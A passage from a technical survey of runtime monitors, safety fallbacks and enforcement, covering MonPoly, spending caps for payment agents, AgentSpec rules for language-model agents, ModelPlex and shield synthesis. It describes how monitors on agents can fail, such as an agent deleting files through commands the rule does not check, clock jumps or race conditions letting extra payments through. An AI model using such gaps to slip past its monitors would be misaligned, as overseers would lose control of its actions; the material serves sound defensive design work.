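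The guarantee holds only while the force stays within the limit of 0.2. Under a steady force of 0.3, x can go from 2.75 to 4.1 before the monitor trips, but the fallback can recover only from below 3.5. If the force exceeds 0.2 for a single step, x can also reach 4.1. The fallback then brings the machine back if there are no further disturbances, but a steady force of 0.2 is enough to push it past 8.

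The fallback should therefore keep controlling the system even outside the set of states for which the designer proved it safe. Hobbs and colleagues recommend switching to a stabilising fallback whenever the system leaves that set or the filtering problem has no solution. They add that if a collision is inevitable, minimising the damage may be better than steering back towards the set.

Al-Eryani measured such a limit in a simulated mobile network, where an attacker's devices placed real extra load on one cell. The fallback kept the network in the safe set with up to 2.0 additional sessions per period and failed at 5.0. The measurements were accurate and the monitor tripped correctly, but the fallback could not counteract the load.

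## Monitoring unbounded data and histories

A payment service gains new customers, invoices and accounts while it runs, whereas a car has the same few variables throughout a journey. Many of the service's rules apply to each customer separately. Plain temporal logic cannot express these rules because it would need a separate basic statement for each customer, including those who sign up later.

### Rules about every customer

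First-order temporal logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" to the temporal operators. Suppose a shop may give a refund only to a customer who has returned something in the last three days. The rule becomes

always, for all customers c: if refund(c) then once[0,3] return(c).

An event such as refund(Ann) consists of a name, refund, and some data, Ann. "Once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier step, and the brackets limit how many days ago that may be. "p since q" means that q held at some step up to now and p has held at every step after it. The variable c ranges over infinitely many possible customer names, so the rule already covers customers who have not signed up yet.

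Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time limits to first-order temporal logic. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) uses it for data-protection rules. Under one example rule, which covers every app, data item, user and purpose, an app may use the data only if the user consented to this earlier in the log. Taken literally, the rule would still allow the use after the user had withdrawn consent. The condition "(not withdraw) since consent" prevents this by requiring that the user has not withdrawn consent since giving it.

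MonPoly is a tool that checks logs or live events against MFOTL formulas. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a fraud rule that forbids users from withdrawing more than $10,000 within 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports her name and the total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the withdrawals are more than 30 days apart.

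The formula for this rule has to include each withdrawal's position in the log because MFOTL works with sets, in which duplicates count once. Without the position, Alice's two withdrawals of $6,000 would count as one, and the monitor would miss the violation.

### What the monitor stores

MonPoly negates the rule and searches for values that make the negation true. For the refund rule, it looks for customers who satisfy "refund(c) and not once[0,3] return(c)". It evaluates the formula from the inside out and computes a relation for each part. Here, each relation is a list of the customers for whom that part is true.

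Only the temporal operators need memory. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, explain the procedure for a rule of this form. The monitor stores each customer's latest return together with its day, and at each step it does the following:

1. Delete every pair that is more than three days old.
2. For each customer who returns something now, replace the old pair, if there is one, with a new one.
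3. List the customers who get a refund now and cross out those who appear in a stored pair. Anyone left is a violation.

| Day | Events | Pairs stored afterwards | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | return(Ann), return(Bob) | (1, Ann), (1, Bob) | none |
| 3 | return(Ann), refund(Bob) | (3, Ann), (1, Bob) | none |
| 5 | refund(Ann), refund(Bob) | (3, Ann) | Bob |

This procedure only reports Bob's refund. A gate can prevent it by running the procedure on the proposed refund first. Basin and colleagues used MonPoly this way in a data-protection framework that checks whether an application may reveal a value.

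The relations MonPoly stores have to be finite. "Not return(c)" is true of infinitely many names, so MonPoly cannot list them. "Refund(c) and not return(c)" is true only of customers getting a refund now, so it can list those. The tool rejects formulas that would produce an infinite list. An alternative implementation stores relations as automata, which can represent some infinite sets, but Basin and colleagues say this is much slower.

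MonPoly also accepts rules about the near future, such as "a manager must approve each report within six days of publication", and waits for the later events before reporting a result. A gate cannot wait that long, so its rules have to be about the past, such as "a manager must approve each report before publication".

The monitor itself can contain errors. MonPoly's developers found and fixed several in its code. They then built VeriMon, whose algorithm they proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. When they compared the two tools' results on random inputs, they found more errors in MonPoly. VeriMon is often slower, but a designer can still use it to test a faster monitor.

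### One small monitor per combination

Parametric monitoring splits the run instead of storing one large relation. For the refund rule, each customer has a monitor that receives only that customer's events and stores only the day of the latest return.

Some rules involve several objects at once. In Java, for example, a program should not use an iterator, which steps through a collection, after changing the underlying data. If the collection comes from a map (a table of keys and values), the rule needs one monitor for each combination of map, collection and iterator. A change to the map goes to every monitor whose combination includes that map. According to *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2011), the number of monitors has no theoretical limit and tends to be enormous in practice.

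Java's garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that the program can no longer reach, helps to limit the number of monitors. An unreachable iterator can never be used again, so the monitor for any combination that includes it will never report anything and should be deleted immediately. If the monitor stayed until the map was also unreachable, a map that lasted for the whole run could keep millions of useless monitors in memory.

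Reger (2017), in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*, describes another use of garbage collection. "The program eventually closes every file it opens" is not a safety property, but once an open file becomes unreachable, the program can never close it, so the violation is certain. Reger proposes analysing the program in advance to find unreachable objects, which could improve both uses of garbage collection.

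A garbage collector cannot determine that a customer will never come back, so for names and account numbers, the designer has to find a point after which the rule no longer needs the record. In the refund rule, this point is three days after the latest return.

Splitting a run by its data also lets many computers share the work. In a case study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked access policies on 26 billion events logged over two years by about 35,000 computers. They divided the log into 10,000 slices, and checking each policy took 1,000 computers between 2 and 12 hours. This audit covered past events, whereas a gate would have to send each new request to the computer that holds the relevant records and wait for its answer.

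### How much history a rule needs

A monitor can check the rule "no transfer within ten minutes of an alarm" by storing only the time of the latest alarm, however long the system runs. Similar methods work for rules about the past that contain no data variables, because the memory required depends on the formula, not the length of the run. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) describes a monitor for Android that computes each answer from the current and previous states alone.

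The rule "never pay the same invoice twice" has no such limit. Like the rule about sent messages, it requires a complete record, so the monitor has to store every invoice number unless the numbers follow a pattern. At 1,000 payments a second and 8 bytes per number, the record grows by 691 MB a day, or about 252 GB a year.

A time window limits the monitor's memory only if the number of events in it is also limited. If the rule forbids paying an invoice twice within 24 hours, the monitor can delete invoice numbers after 24 hours, but at 1,000 payments a second it still has to store 86.4 million of them, and twice as many if the rate doubles. The designer therefore has to limit the rate or reserve enough memory for the highest possible rate. *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola* (2026) argues that monitors for embedded systems need memory limits that don't depend on how long they run, and describes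 tools that analyse the specification for such limits in advance.

### A spending cap of 1,000 per recipient per day

Ray uses a spending cap as an example for software agents that move money. The monitor keeps a counter for each pair of recipient and day, and a missing counter counts as zero. It allows a payment if the counter plus the new amount is at most the cap, and then adds the amount to the counter. With a cap of 1,000, four payments on the same day have these results:

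| Payment | Test | Result | Counters afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 to A | 0 + 600 ≤ 1,000 | passes | A: 600 |
| 300 to A | 600 + 300 ≤ 1,000 | passes | A: 900 |
| 200 to A | 900 + 200 > 1,000 | blocked | A: 900 |
| 900 to B | 0 + 900 ≤ 1,000 | passes | A: 900, B: 900 |

The blocked payment leaves A's counter unchanged, so a payment of 100 to A would still pass. The monitor can delete both counters once the day is over and no late payment can still count towards it. It therefore stores at most one counter for each of the day's recipients, plus any it keeps for late payments. Deleting a counter too early would reset it to zero and let the agent spend the cap again.

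This rule allows a payment of 1,000 to A at 23:59 and another 1,000 two minutes later. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent that, but the monitor would have to store the time and amount of every payment from the last 24 hours.

The check and the addition must be one indivisible step. If A's counter is at 600 and two payments of 300 arrive together, both could pass the check before either is added, and A would receive 1,200. The monitor should also save the new total to disk before it releases the payment. If it crashed and restarted from a copy made after the first payment to A, it would find 600 on the counter and allow the payment of 200, bringing A's actual total to 1,100.

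Ray's design assumes a trusted clock. If the clock jumps ahead by a day, the monitor starts a new counter for A, and A can receive another 1,000 on top of the 900. If someone corrects the clock after the monitor has deleted the old counter, A can receive a further 1,000, making 2,900 in one day. A clock that stops causes only unnecessary refusals. To guard against jumps, the monitor can refuse to reopen a day whose counters it has deleted, and compare the clock with an independent timer before it starts a new day.

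Even a small clock error can let through twice the daily cap. If the clock is two minutes slow, a payment of 1,000 at 00:01 counts towards the previous day, and another 1,000 can follow at 00:03. If the error is never more than two minutes, the monitor can prevent this by counting every payment within two minutes of midnight towards both days and rejecting any that would exceed either day's cap.

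### Rule languages for software agents

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for example to run a program or transfer money, and a monitor can check each call. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, but a new colleague might also be called Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The condition has to check the account, not just the name, or the colleague would be mistaken for the son.

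The monitor can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out an action chosen in advance, or having the language model examine and revise its own plan. Only stopping is fail-safe without further conditions. A revised plan comes from the same untrusted model, so the monitor has to check that plan too.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, with rules they wrote by hand and with rules written by OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024:

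| Agent | Risky cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming agent | 750 instructions | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run | Caught 87% of risky programs |
| Household robot | 250 tasks | No hazardous task completed | Caught 71% of hazardous tasks |
| Self-driving car | 8 scenarios | No violation in any scenario | Prevented violations in 5 |

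The 333 flagged programs are 79 percent of the total, but the paper reports over 90 percent. The difference probably comes from two categories whose 58 programs all lacked the risky code requested in the instructions. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The authors also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

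Without rules, the household robot carried out between 0 and 79 percent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. The rules reduced this to zero in every category, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Wang and colleagues put the overhead in the range of milliseconds. (Asking the user takes as long as the user needs to answer.)

These results show that rules can stop dangers known to the people who write them. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The rules that o1 wrote were tested on new cases from the same datasets and missed 29 percent of the hazardous household tasks. The paper also reports a precision of 96 percent for the household agent, so few of the tasks the rules flagged were safe, but a fail-safe monitor depends on how many dangers it misses.

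A rule can also miss an action that the agent performs in an unexpected way. Schneider noted this problem with sending messages. One suggested check for file deletion searches the agent's code for a particular command, but Python has several other commands that delete files.

AgentSpec's conditions concern the current state and the proposed action. The language has no "once" or "since", no quantifiers and no counters, so it cannot directly express the spending cap or a rule against sending e-mails after reading a confidential file. A programmer can write the missing part as a condition such as "exceeds_daily_cap", an ordinary Python function that can keep its own records. But this hides the counters and the clock from reviewers and analysis tools, just as plain LTL hides arithmetic. Ray mentions a system by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that uses a solver to enforce constraints on the order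 of an agent's actions.

A richer language would not help with every requirement. The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is still not a safety property, and a rule against e-mailing personal data depends on judging whether the text contains such data, a judgement that can be wrong.

### When memory runs out or events arrive late

A monitor that runs out of memory should not delete records by age alone, because the safety of deleting a record depends on whether it permits or blocks later actions. If a rule allows payment only of approved invoices, losing an approval is safe because the monitor will only refuse a valid payment. But losing a payment record is unsafe if a rule forbids paying an invoice twice, since the monitor could then allow a second payment.

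The same distinction applies to compressed records. HashMon, a variant of MonPoly, can replace long values with short random codes, which reduced memory use by a third in a test on Amazon reviews. Occasionally, two values get the same code. Under the rule against double payment, the monitor would then refuse a new invoice because its code matches that of a paid one. Under the approval rule, the same kind of match would let an unapproved invoice be paid.

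To enforce the spending cap, the monitor can refuse payments to new recipients when it has no room for more counters. A less drastic solution is to use one shared counter for all further recipients that day, with the same cap of 1,000. No single recipient can receive more than the shared total, so the cap still holds for each.

Late events create a similar problem. Suppose that at 10:00:00 a user withdraws an agent's permission to send e-mails, but the monitor receives the withdrawal five seconds later. The monitor allows an e-mail sent at 10:00:02, even though it correctly applied the rule to everything it had received.

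*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitoring method for messages that arrive late or not at all. It uses a third truth value, "unknown", for statements that depend on missing events. When a late message arrives, some unknown values become true or false, but the monitor never has to retract an answer. *POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) describes a tool based on this approach that processes each message immediately and reports a violation as soon as a message reveals it. *TimelyMon* (Reese, Silva and Traytel) describes a tool that also accepts events out of order and supports full MFOTL quantifiers, but needs correct time stamps.

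A fail-safe gate has to treat "unknown" as a refusal, and it also has to detect missing messages. If messages carry consecutive numbers, a gap between 2 and 4 shows that message 3 has not arrived. But if the missing message is the latest one, such as a withdrawal of permission, there is no gap. The designer can solve this by letting permission expire, so that the agent may send an e-mail only if the user's device has renewed the permission within the last minute. A lost renewal then stops the agent, and a lost withdrawal lets it continue for at most a minute, as long as the monitor counts from when the device sent the renewal.

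When several servers approve payments, they can jointly exceed a limit before they exchange records. If the limit is 1,000 per recipient per day, two servers could each approve 600 to A before either receives the other's record. Capping each server at 500 per recipient per day keeps the total within 1,000 even if they never communicate, but both would then refuse a single payment of 600.

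## Deriving the monitor from a model of the system

A monitor for a physical machine often has to draw conclusions about things no sensor measures, such as whether a heating element has failed, whereas a rule about invoices concerns only events the monitor receives. To do this, the monitor needs an assumption model, which describes how the designer expects the system to behave. The model also lets the monitor report a violation earlier, as soon as every behaviour the model still allows leads to one. If the readings match no behaviour in the model, the monitor can raise an alarm, since proofs based on the model no longer apply.

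### Proving a model of the car safe

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors from safety proofs. The proof is about a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the program could repeat these two steps:

1. The controller chooses an acceleration a. If the gap d is at least G(v), it may choose any value from −5 to 2 m/s². Otherwise it must choose −5.
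2. For at most 0.1 s, the gap changes at the rate −v and the speed v changes at the rate a.

G(v) is the gap at which the car can accelerate fully for one more cycle and still stop in time, for example 42.8 m at 20 m/s. (A standstill needs a separate case, because the brakes may stop the car partway through a cycle.)

As in Simplex, the proof does not depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted commands. The designer looks for an invariant, here d ≥ v²/10, and uses a theorem prover to show that the invariant is true at the start, that both steps preserve it, and that it implies d ≥ 0.

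This proof does not cover a car with worn brakes. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex therefore checks during operation whether the car behaves like the model.

The monitor has to react when the car's behavior is about to deviate from the model, while the invariant is still true. If it waited for the invariant to fail, the proof would no longer guarantee that braking would work.

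### Turning the proof into arithmetic

Suppose the sensors report a gap d and a speed v, and then d⁺ and v⁺ after a time t. ModelPlex starts from the claim that some run of the hybrid program leads from the first pair to the second. A computer cannot easily evaluate this claim while the car is moving, because it refers to a loop, free choices and differential equations. The theorem prover simplifies it in advance:

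1. It replaces the loop with a single pass, since the monitor will repeat the check in every cycle.
2. It turns each test in the program into a condition on the numbers.
3. It replaces the differential equations with their solutions, here v⁺ = v + at and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2.
4. It removes the remaining "there is" statements.

The last step is quantifier elimination, which converts a formula containing "there is" or "for all" into an equivalent one without them. For example, if the monitor cannot read the command, the condition on the speed after 0.1 s is "there is an a between −5 and 2 such that v⁺ = v + 0.1a". This is equivalent to v − 0.5 ≤ v⁺ ≤ v + 0.2.

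The prover can discard any resulting conditions that are true for all real numbers, and the rest form the monitor. Doing this in advance matters because deciding whether a formula is true for all real numbers can take time doubly exponential in its length, while evaluating it for one set of readings takes time proportional to its length.

Mitsch and Platzer generated controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed limit system. Their newer tool took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds for each, and the formulas contained 12 to 163 operators. An older version had produced a formula with 2,452 operators for the speed limit system because it repeated similar conditions in many branches of the proof.

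### The controller, prediction and model monitors

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which check different parts of a cycle. For the car, they could use these conditions:

| Monitor | When it runs | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller monitor | Before a command takes effect | a = −5, or both d ≥ G(v) and −5 ≤ a ≤ 2 |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect | d ≥ 0.1v + 0.005(a + 0.5) + (v + 0.1(a + 0.5))²/10 |
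| Model monitor | At the next reading | v⁺ = v + at, d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2, v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1 |

The controller monitor plays the role of the decision module in Simplex. It lets a command through if the verified program could have issued the same command.

The prediction monitor allows for a limited deviation from the model during the next cycle. The condition in the table assumes that the actual acceleration can exceed the command by up to 0.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² then requires a gap of 43.02 m instead of 42.81 m.

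This allowance covers only one cycle. If the brakes always deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the fallback uses the same weak brakes as the controller. The designer has to include such lasting deviations in the verified model, here by repeating the proof with the weaker brakes.

The model monitor checks whether the car moved as the model predicts. Suppose the fallback begins to brake at 20 m/s, 43 m from the obstacle, but the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later the speed is 19.7 m/s instead of the predicted 19.5 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the car now needs 65 m to stop and has only 41 m. The monitor could not have detected the problem earlier by watching gentle braking, because a run tests only the parts of the model it uses, and this model differs from the real car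 only when the driver or controller calls for braking harder than 3 m/s².

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove two theorems about recovery that reflect this difference. A fallback can always repair a forbidden command, because the monitor discards the command before it has any physical effect. For a physical deviation, the theorem guarantees only that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had intervened at the start of the deviating cycle, but the sensors reveal the deviation only after that point.

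In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, the deviation was small enough for the fallback to succeed. A water tank's controller ran every two seconds. At 4 s it chose an inflow that could have made the tank overflow, and the controller monitor replaced this command. From 12 to 14 s, extra water flowed in. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commands were correct. The model monitor detected it at 14 s, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

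### Tolerances and machine code

The equations in the model monitor would cause constant false alarms on a real car, because no sensor is exact. The designer therefore includes the expected errors in the hybrid program before deriving the monitor. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s.

The tolerance also hides real faults. Over a cycle of 0.1 s, a braking shortfall of 1 m/s² changes the speed by only 0.1 m/s, which is within the tolerance. The safety proof would therefore have to cover brakes that deliver only 4 m/s², which need 50 m to stop the car from 20 m/s. Comparing readings one second apart would reveal any shortfall of more than 0.1 m/s², but only after a second of braking.

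The computer that evaluates the formula also rounds its numbers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) represents each real number by two machine numbers that enclose it. The monitor accepts a command only if the test succeeds for all values in between, so rounding can cause an unnecessary stop but cannot let a forbidden command through. The tool also proves that translation into machine code preserves the safety result.

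The method was tested on a small robot that drives slowly and can stop almost at once. If V is the robot's top speed and ε is the longest time between checks, the robot may drive only when the gap is at least εV. Otherwise it must set its speed to zero. The guarantee depends on some unverified parts, including a handwritten parser and the arithmetic solver. It also assumes the isolation that Schneider requires.

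### Four verdicts about a water heater

ModelPlex compares each reading with the one before. Other conclusions require a longer series of readings. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, consider a water heater with these rules:

- The water starts at 0 degrees and stays between 0 and 100.
- While the heater is on, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 100, and then stays there.
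- While the heater is off, the temperature falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 0.
- A heater that is on stays on unless a fault occurs.
- A switch-on command turns the heater on at the next step, unless there is a fault.
- Faults are permanent.

The monitor can read the temperature and the switch-on command, but not whether the heater is on or has a fault. The requirement is that after every switch-on command the water eventually reaches 100 degrees.

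Suppose someone switches the heater on and the monitor reads 0, 20 and 10 degrees. Without a model, the monitor cannot reach a verdict, because the temperature might still rise to 100. With the model, it can infer that the heater was on during the first step, because the temperature rose, and off during the second, because it fell. Only a fault can turn the heater off, and faults are permanent, so the water will never reach 100 degrees. The model therefore lets the monitor detect that the requirement, a liveness property, is violated.

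To reach a verdict, the monitor asks whether any infinite run of the model matches the readings and satisfies the requirement, and whether any matches the readings and violates it:

| A matching run satisfies the requirement | A matching run violates it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Conditionally true |
| No | Yes | Conditionally false |
| No | No | Out of model |

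"Conditionally" means the verdict depends on the model. A rise from 20 to 25 degrees would give the verdict "out of model", because the rules allow no rise of less than 10. But the monitor does not always give this verdict when the system departs from the model. If someone poured cold water into the tank and the temperature fell from 20 to 10 degrees, the monitor would wrongly report a heater fault.

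The published model has an error of this kind. Its formula requires a rise of at least 10 degrees whenever the heater is on and the water is below 100. The temperature cannot exceed 100, so a working heater has no permitted next state at 95 degrees. If the monitor reads 80 and then 95, every remaining infinite run has a fault, so the monitor reports a violation even though the heater works. If the next reading is 100, the verdict changes to "out of model". Allowing a smaller final rise would correct the error.

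### The belief state as a formula

The monitor can store a belief state instead of all past readings. The belief state is the set of all states the system might be in, given the readings so far. For the heater, the monitor stores this set as a formula.

Let t be the temperature, let h mean that the heater is on, and let f mean that it has a fault. At each step, the monitor uses the old belief state and the rules to form the statement "there are earlier values of t, h and f that fit the old belief state and lead to the present ones". Quantifier elimination removes the earlier values, which leaves a formula about the present. The monitor then adds the new reading to this formula.

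| Reading | Prediction before the reading | Belief state after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | t = 0 | t = 0 |
| 20 | (t = 0 or 10 ≤ t ≤ 20) and (h or f) | t = 20 and (h or f) |
| 10 | (30 ≤ t ≤ 40 and (h or f)) or (0 ≤ t ≤ 10 and f and not h) | t = 10 and f and not h |

After the second reading, the heater may still be on, or a fault may have turned it off. The third reading rules out the first possibility, so the heater must be faulty and off.

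The actual algorithm keeps two belief states, one for runs that satisfy the requirement and one for runs that violate it. Each also contains variables that record what is still needed to meet the requirement, such as reaching 100 degrees. After every reading, the monitor checks whether each belief state is empty, meaning that no infinite run of the corresponding kind starts from it. The formula alone does not always show that a belief state is empty. For example, the faulty heater at 10 degrees is a possible state, but no run from it reaches 100.

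Cimatti and colleagues therefore start with the check that needs the least computation. A solver tests whether any values satisfy the formula. If some do, a limited search looks for a suitable run. If that search fails, a full model checker tries to prove that no such run exists. If the limited search finds every run that exists, the full model checker is needed at most twice for each series of readings, because an empty belief state stays empty.

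### Deadlines and early action

A deadline makes the benefit of prediction easier to measure. Suppose the water has to reach 100 degrees within seven steps of the command. After four steps, the temperature can rise by at most 60 degrees in the three that remain. If the water is below 40 degrees at that point, the monitor can report a violation three steps before the deadline. A reading of exactly 40 would still be inconclusive.

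But by the time this warning comes, the same heater can no longer meet the deadline, because "conditionally false" means that no behaviour in the model can avoid the violation. The designer can give the monitor a stricter requirement, such as "the heater never has a fault". The readings 0, 20 and 10 prove a fault after two steps. A backup heater that started at once and added 20 degrees per step could then reach 100 in time, since 10 + 5 × 20 is 110.

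### Slow answers and growing formulas

Cimatti and colleagues compared several versions of the monitor on a laptop. For the three heater readings and both requirements, the optimised version with quantifier elimination took 13 s in total. A simpler version, which gives the model checker the whole series of readings, took 2.3 s but computed a verdict only for the last reading. The model checker's task grows with every reading, so this version becomes too slow on longer runs.

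The fastest version took 0.9 s. It keeps the earlier steps in the solver and adds each new reading as a condition, which avoids most of the quantifier elimination. It also resumes each search where the last one stopped, because adding conditions cannot make an unsolvable formula solvable. When the stored steps exceed a set limit, or the search ends without an answer, it uses quantifier elimination to condense them into a new belief state.

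The researchers also tested 55 common patterns of temporal requirements, each on ten random series of 50 readings. On most patterns, the incremental version was about ten times faster than the optimised version with quantifier elimination.

Even so, 0.9 s for three readings is too slow for a car that needs a decision every tenth of a second. The paper suggests the method for systems with infrequent observations, such as planetary explorers.

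Memory can also be a problem, because the formula for the belief state has no maximum size. One common method of quantifier elimination combines every lower bound on a variable with every upper bound. If a formula has ten of each, eliminating the variable produces 100 inequalities. If half of these are lower bounds on the next variable and half are upper bounds, eliminating that variable produces 2,500. Many may be redundant, but identifying the redundant ones takes time. The heater's formula stays short because each reading determines the temperature. A hidden numerical variable, such as the temperature of the heating element, could make the formula grow.

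Some solver calls may never produce an answer. The solvers search for a violating run that eventually loops, but in an infinite-state system, a run can violate the requirement without ever returning to an earlier state, for example because a counter keeps rising. Cimatti and colleagues point out that neither their limited search nor their full model checker can find such a violation.

The monitor therefore needs a time limit. As with any missing answer, the fail-safe response to a timeout is to raise an alarm and switch to the fallback. The monitor should not return "inconclusive" after a timeout, because the system keeps running after that verdict. "Inconclusive" is normal while the heater works, since a fault may or may not occur later, and an alarm each time would interrupt every healthy run. After a timeout, however, the correct verdict could be "conditionally false", and the monitor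 could miss a violation that the readings already prove. The limit must also leave enough time for the switch. If the fallback must take over within 5 s of a reading and switching takes 1 s, the monitor has less than 4 s for all its solver calls.

### Correcting commands between clock ticks

The monitors described so far use a model to judge what the system does. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide when to change a command. It expresses the requirement as a hybrid automaton, which has several modes, each with its own differential equations and a condition that must remain true while the system is in that mode. Each switch to another mode also has a condition, which must be true when the switch happens. An additional mode represents failure.

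The enforcer receives one command per second, which it can pass on, suppress or delay. It also calculates how the system moves between commands, so it can insert a command of its own when a mode's condition is about to fail.

In their example, a car follows another that drives at a constant 50 km/h. The gap must stay above 10 m, but a faulty controller keeps accelerating. The designers divide the range of gaps into zones and allow acceleration only above 100 m. The car starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, and the enforcer intervenes four times:

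| Time | Controller's command | Gap | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | Accelerate | 98.9 m | Delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap exceeds 100 m |
| 5.22 s | None | 100 m | Inserts a command to hold speed |
| 9 s | Accelerate | 79.2 m | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | None | 70 m | Inserts a command to slow down |

After 15 s the gap is 55.6 m and the car is about 1 m/s faster than the one in front. Without the enforcer, the same commands eventually reduce the gap to less than 10 m.

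The result depends on the car in front keeping a constant speed. The formal definition gives the enforcer a new observation every second, but the published algorithm reads the surroundings only at the start and calculates everything else from the model. Suppose the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² from 10.67 s until it stops. The car behind, slowing at 1 m/s², would hit it about five seconds later, when the algorithm would still calculate a gap of 55 m. An implementation has to update the state from the sensors at every tick and should also check whether the readings still match the model.

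The paper's test for whether a requirement is enforceable also has a gap. A requirement passes if, in every permitted state, some event leads to a permitted state. But the automaton includes an event that is always available and changes nothing, so every requirement passes. Even the state of a car moving at 20 m/s, 11 m behind an obstacle, meets the condition, although the car is about to come too close. A useful test would have to check whether each permitted state is recoverable.

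Sarwar and colleagues limit their method to classes of hybrid automata for which an algorithm can determine which states are reachable. In the cruise control example, the enforcer took 4.67 ms per event on average, well within the one-second cycle. They do not report the longest response time.

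## Building a shield that corrects actions over infinite domains

A shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, so a permitted action must exist at every step. The designer can check this in advance by treating the specification as a game between the system and its environment. In each turn, the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and then the system chooses the outputs, such as commands. The system wins if the whole run satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Shield synthesis constructs a shield automatically by solving this game.

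### The game for a traffic light

Bloem and colleagues solve the game for systems with finitely many states. Suppose the designer of their traffic light adds an amber phase, so that a green light can only stay green or change to amber, and amber always changes to red. Both roads must still have red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches. The solver works backwards from the positions where the system is stuck:

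1. It removes every position in which some input leaves the system without a permitted output. If the highway is green and an emergency vehicle approaches, the light must be red at once but can only change to amber. The solver removes this position, and the one with the farm road green for the same reason.
2. It forbids every output that leads to a removed position. Here, this means turning either light green.
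3. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. If both roads are red, or one is amber, the system can always respond with red, so these positions remain.

The remaining positions and outputs form the winning region. It contains the starting position, with both roads red, so the specification is realizable. But the resulting shield would never let either light turn green. The designer can fix this by giving the lights one extra step to reach red.

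While the system runs, the shield allows any output in the winning region and replaces any other output with one from that region. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied this method to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) note in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the method guarantees a safe action in every state but works only for discrete states and actions.

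### The same game with numbers

If the inputs and outputs are numbers, each player has infinitely many moves. In 2025, Rodríguez and colleagues used a small example in which the environment chooses x, the system chooses y, and two rules apply in every turn:

- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
- If x is at least 2, the present y must be below x.

Suppose x and y are whole numbers, and the environment sets x to 1 and then 2. The 1 requires the second y to be at least 2, and the 2 requires the same y to be at most 1. No whole number meets both conditions, so the specification is unrealizable. The two rules don't contradict each other, since both hold when x is always 5 and y is always 3, but a shield cannot choose its inputs.

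Over the real numbers, y = 1.5 meets both conditions. The system can play 1.5 in every turn, whatever x is, so the specification is realizable.

The designer therefore has to choose the domain that matches the actuator. If a motor accepts only whole numbers, it will round 1.5 to 1 or 2, and either value breaks a rule. For such a motor, the designer can change the second rule to "y must be at most x". The system can then always play 2, as Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024) point out in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*.

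### Boolean abstraction

*Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2023) turns the game over numbers into a finite game that is realizable exactly when the original is.

They first replace each arithmetic condition with a true-or-false (Boolean) variable. In the whole-number example, let P stand for x < 2, Q for y > 1 and R for y < x. The rules become "if P, then next Q" and "if not P, then R". By themselves, these rules are too easy to satisfy. The system could make Q and R true in every turn, even when P is true, although y would then have to be a whole number above 1 and below 2, which doesn't exist.

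The next step is to find out which combinations of Q and R the system can actually choose for each x. A solver sorts the inputs into classes that leave the system the same options:

| Input | Q and R | Q, not R | R, not Q | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x ≤ 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x = 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| x ≥ 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |

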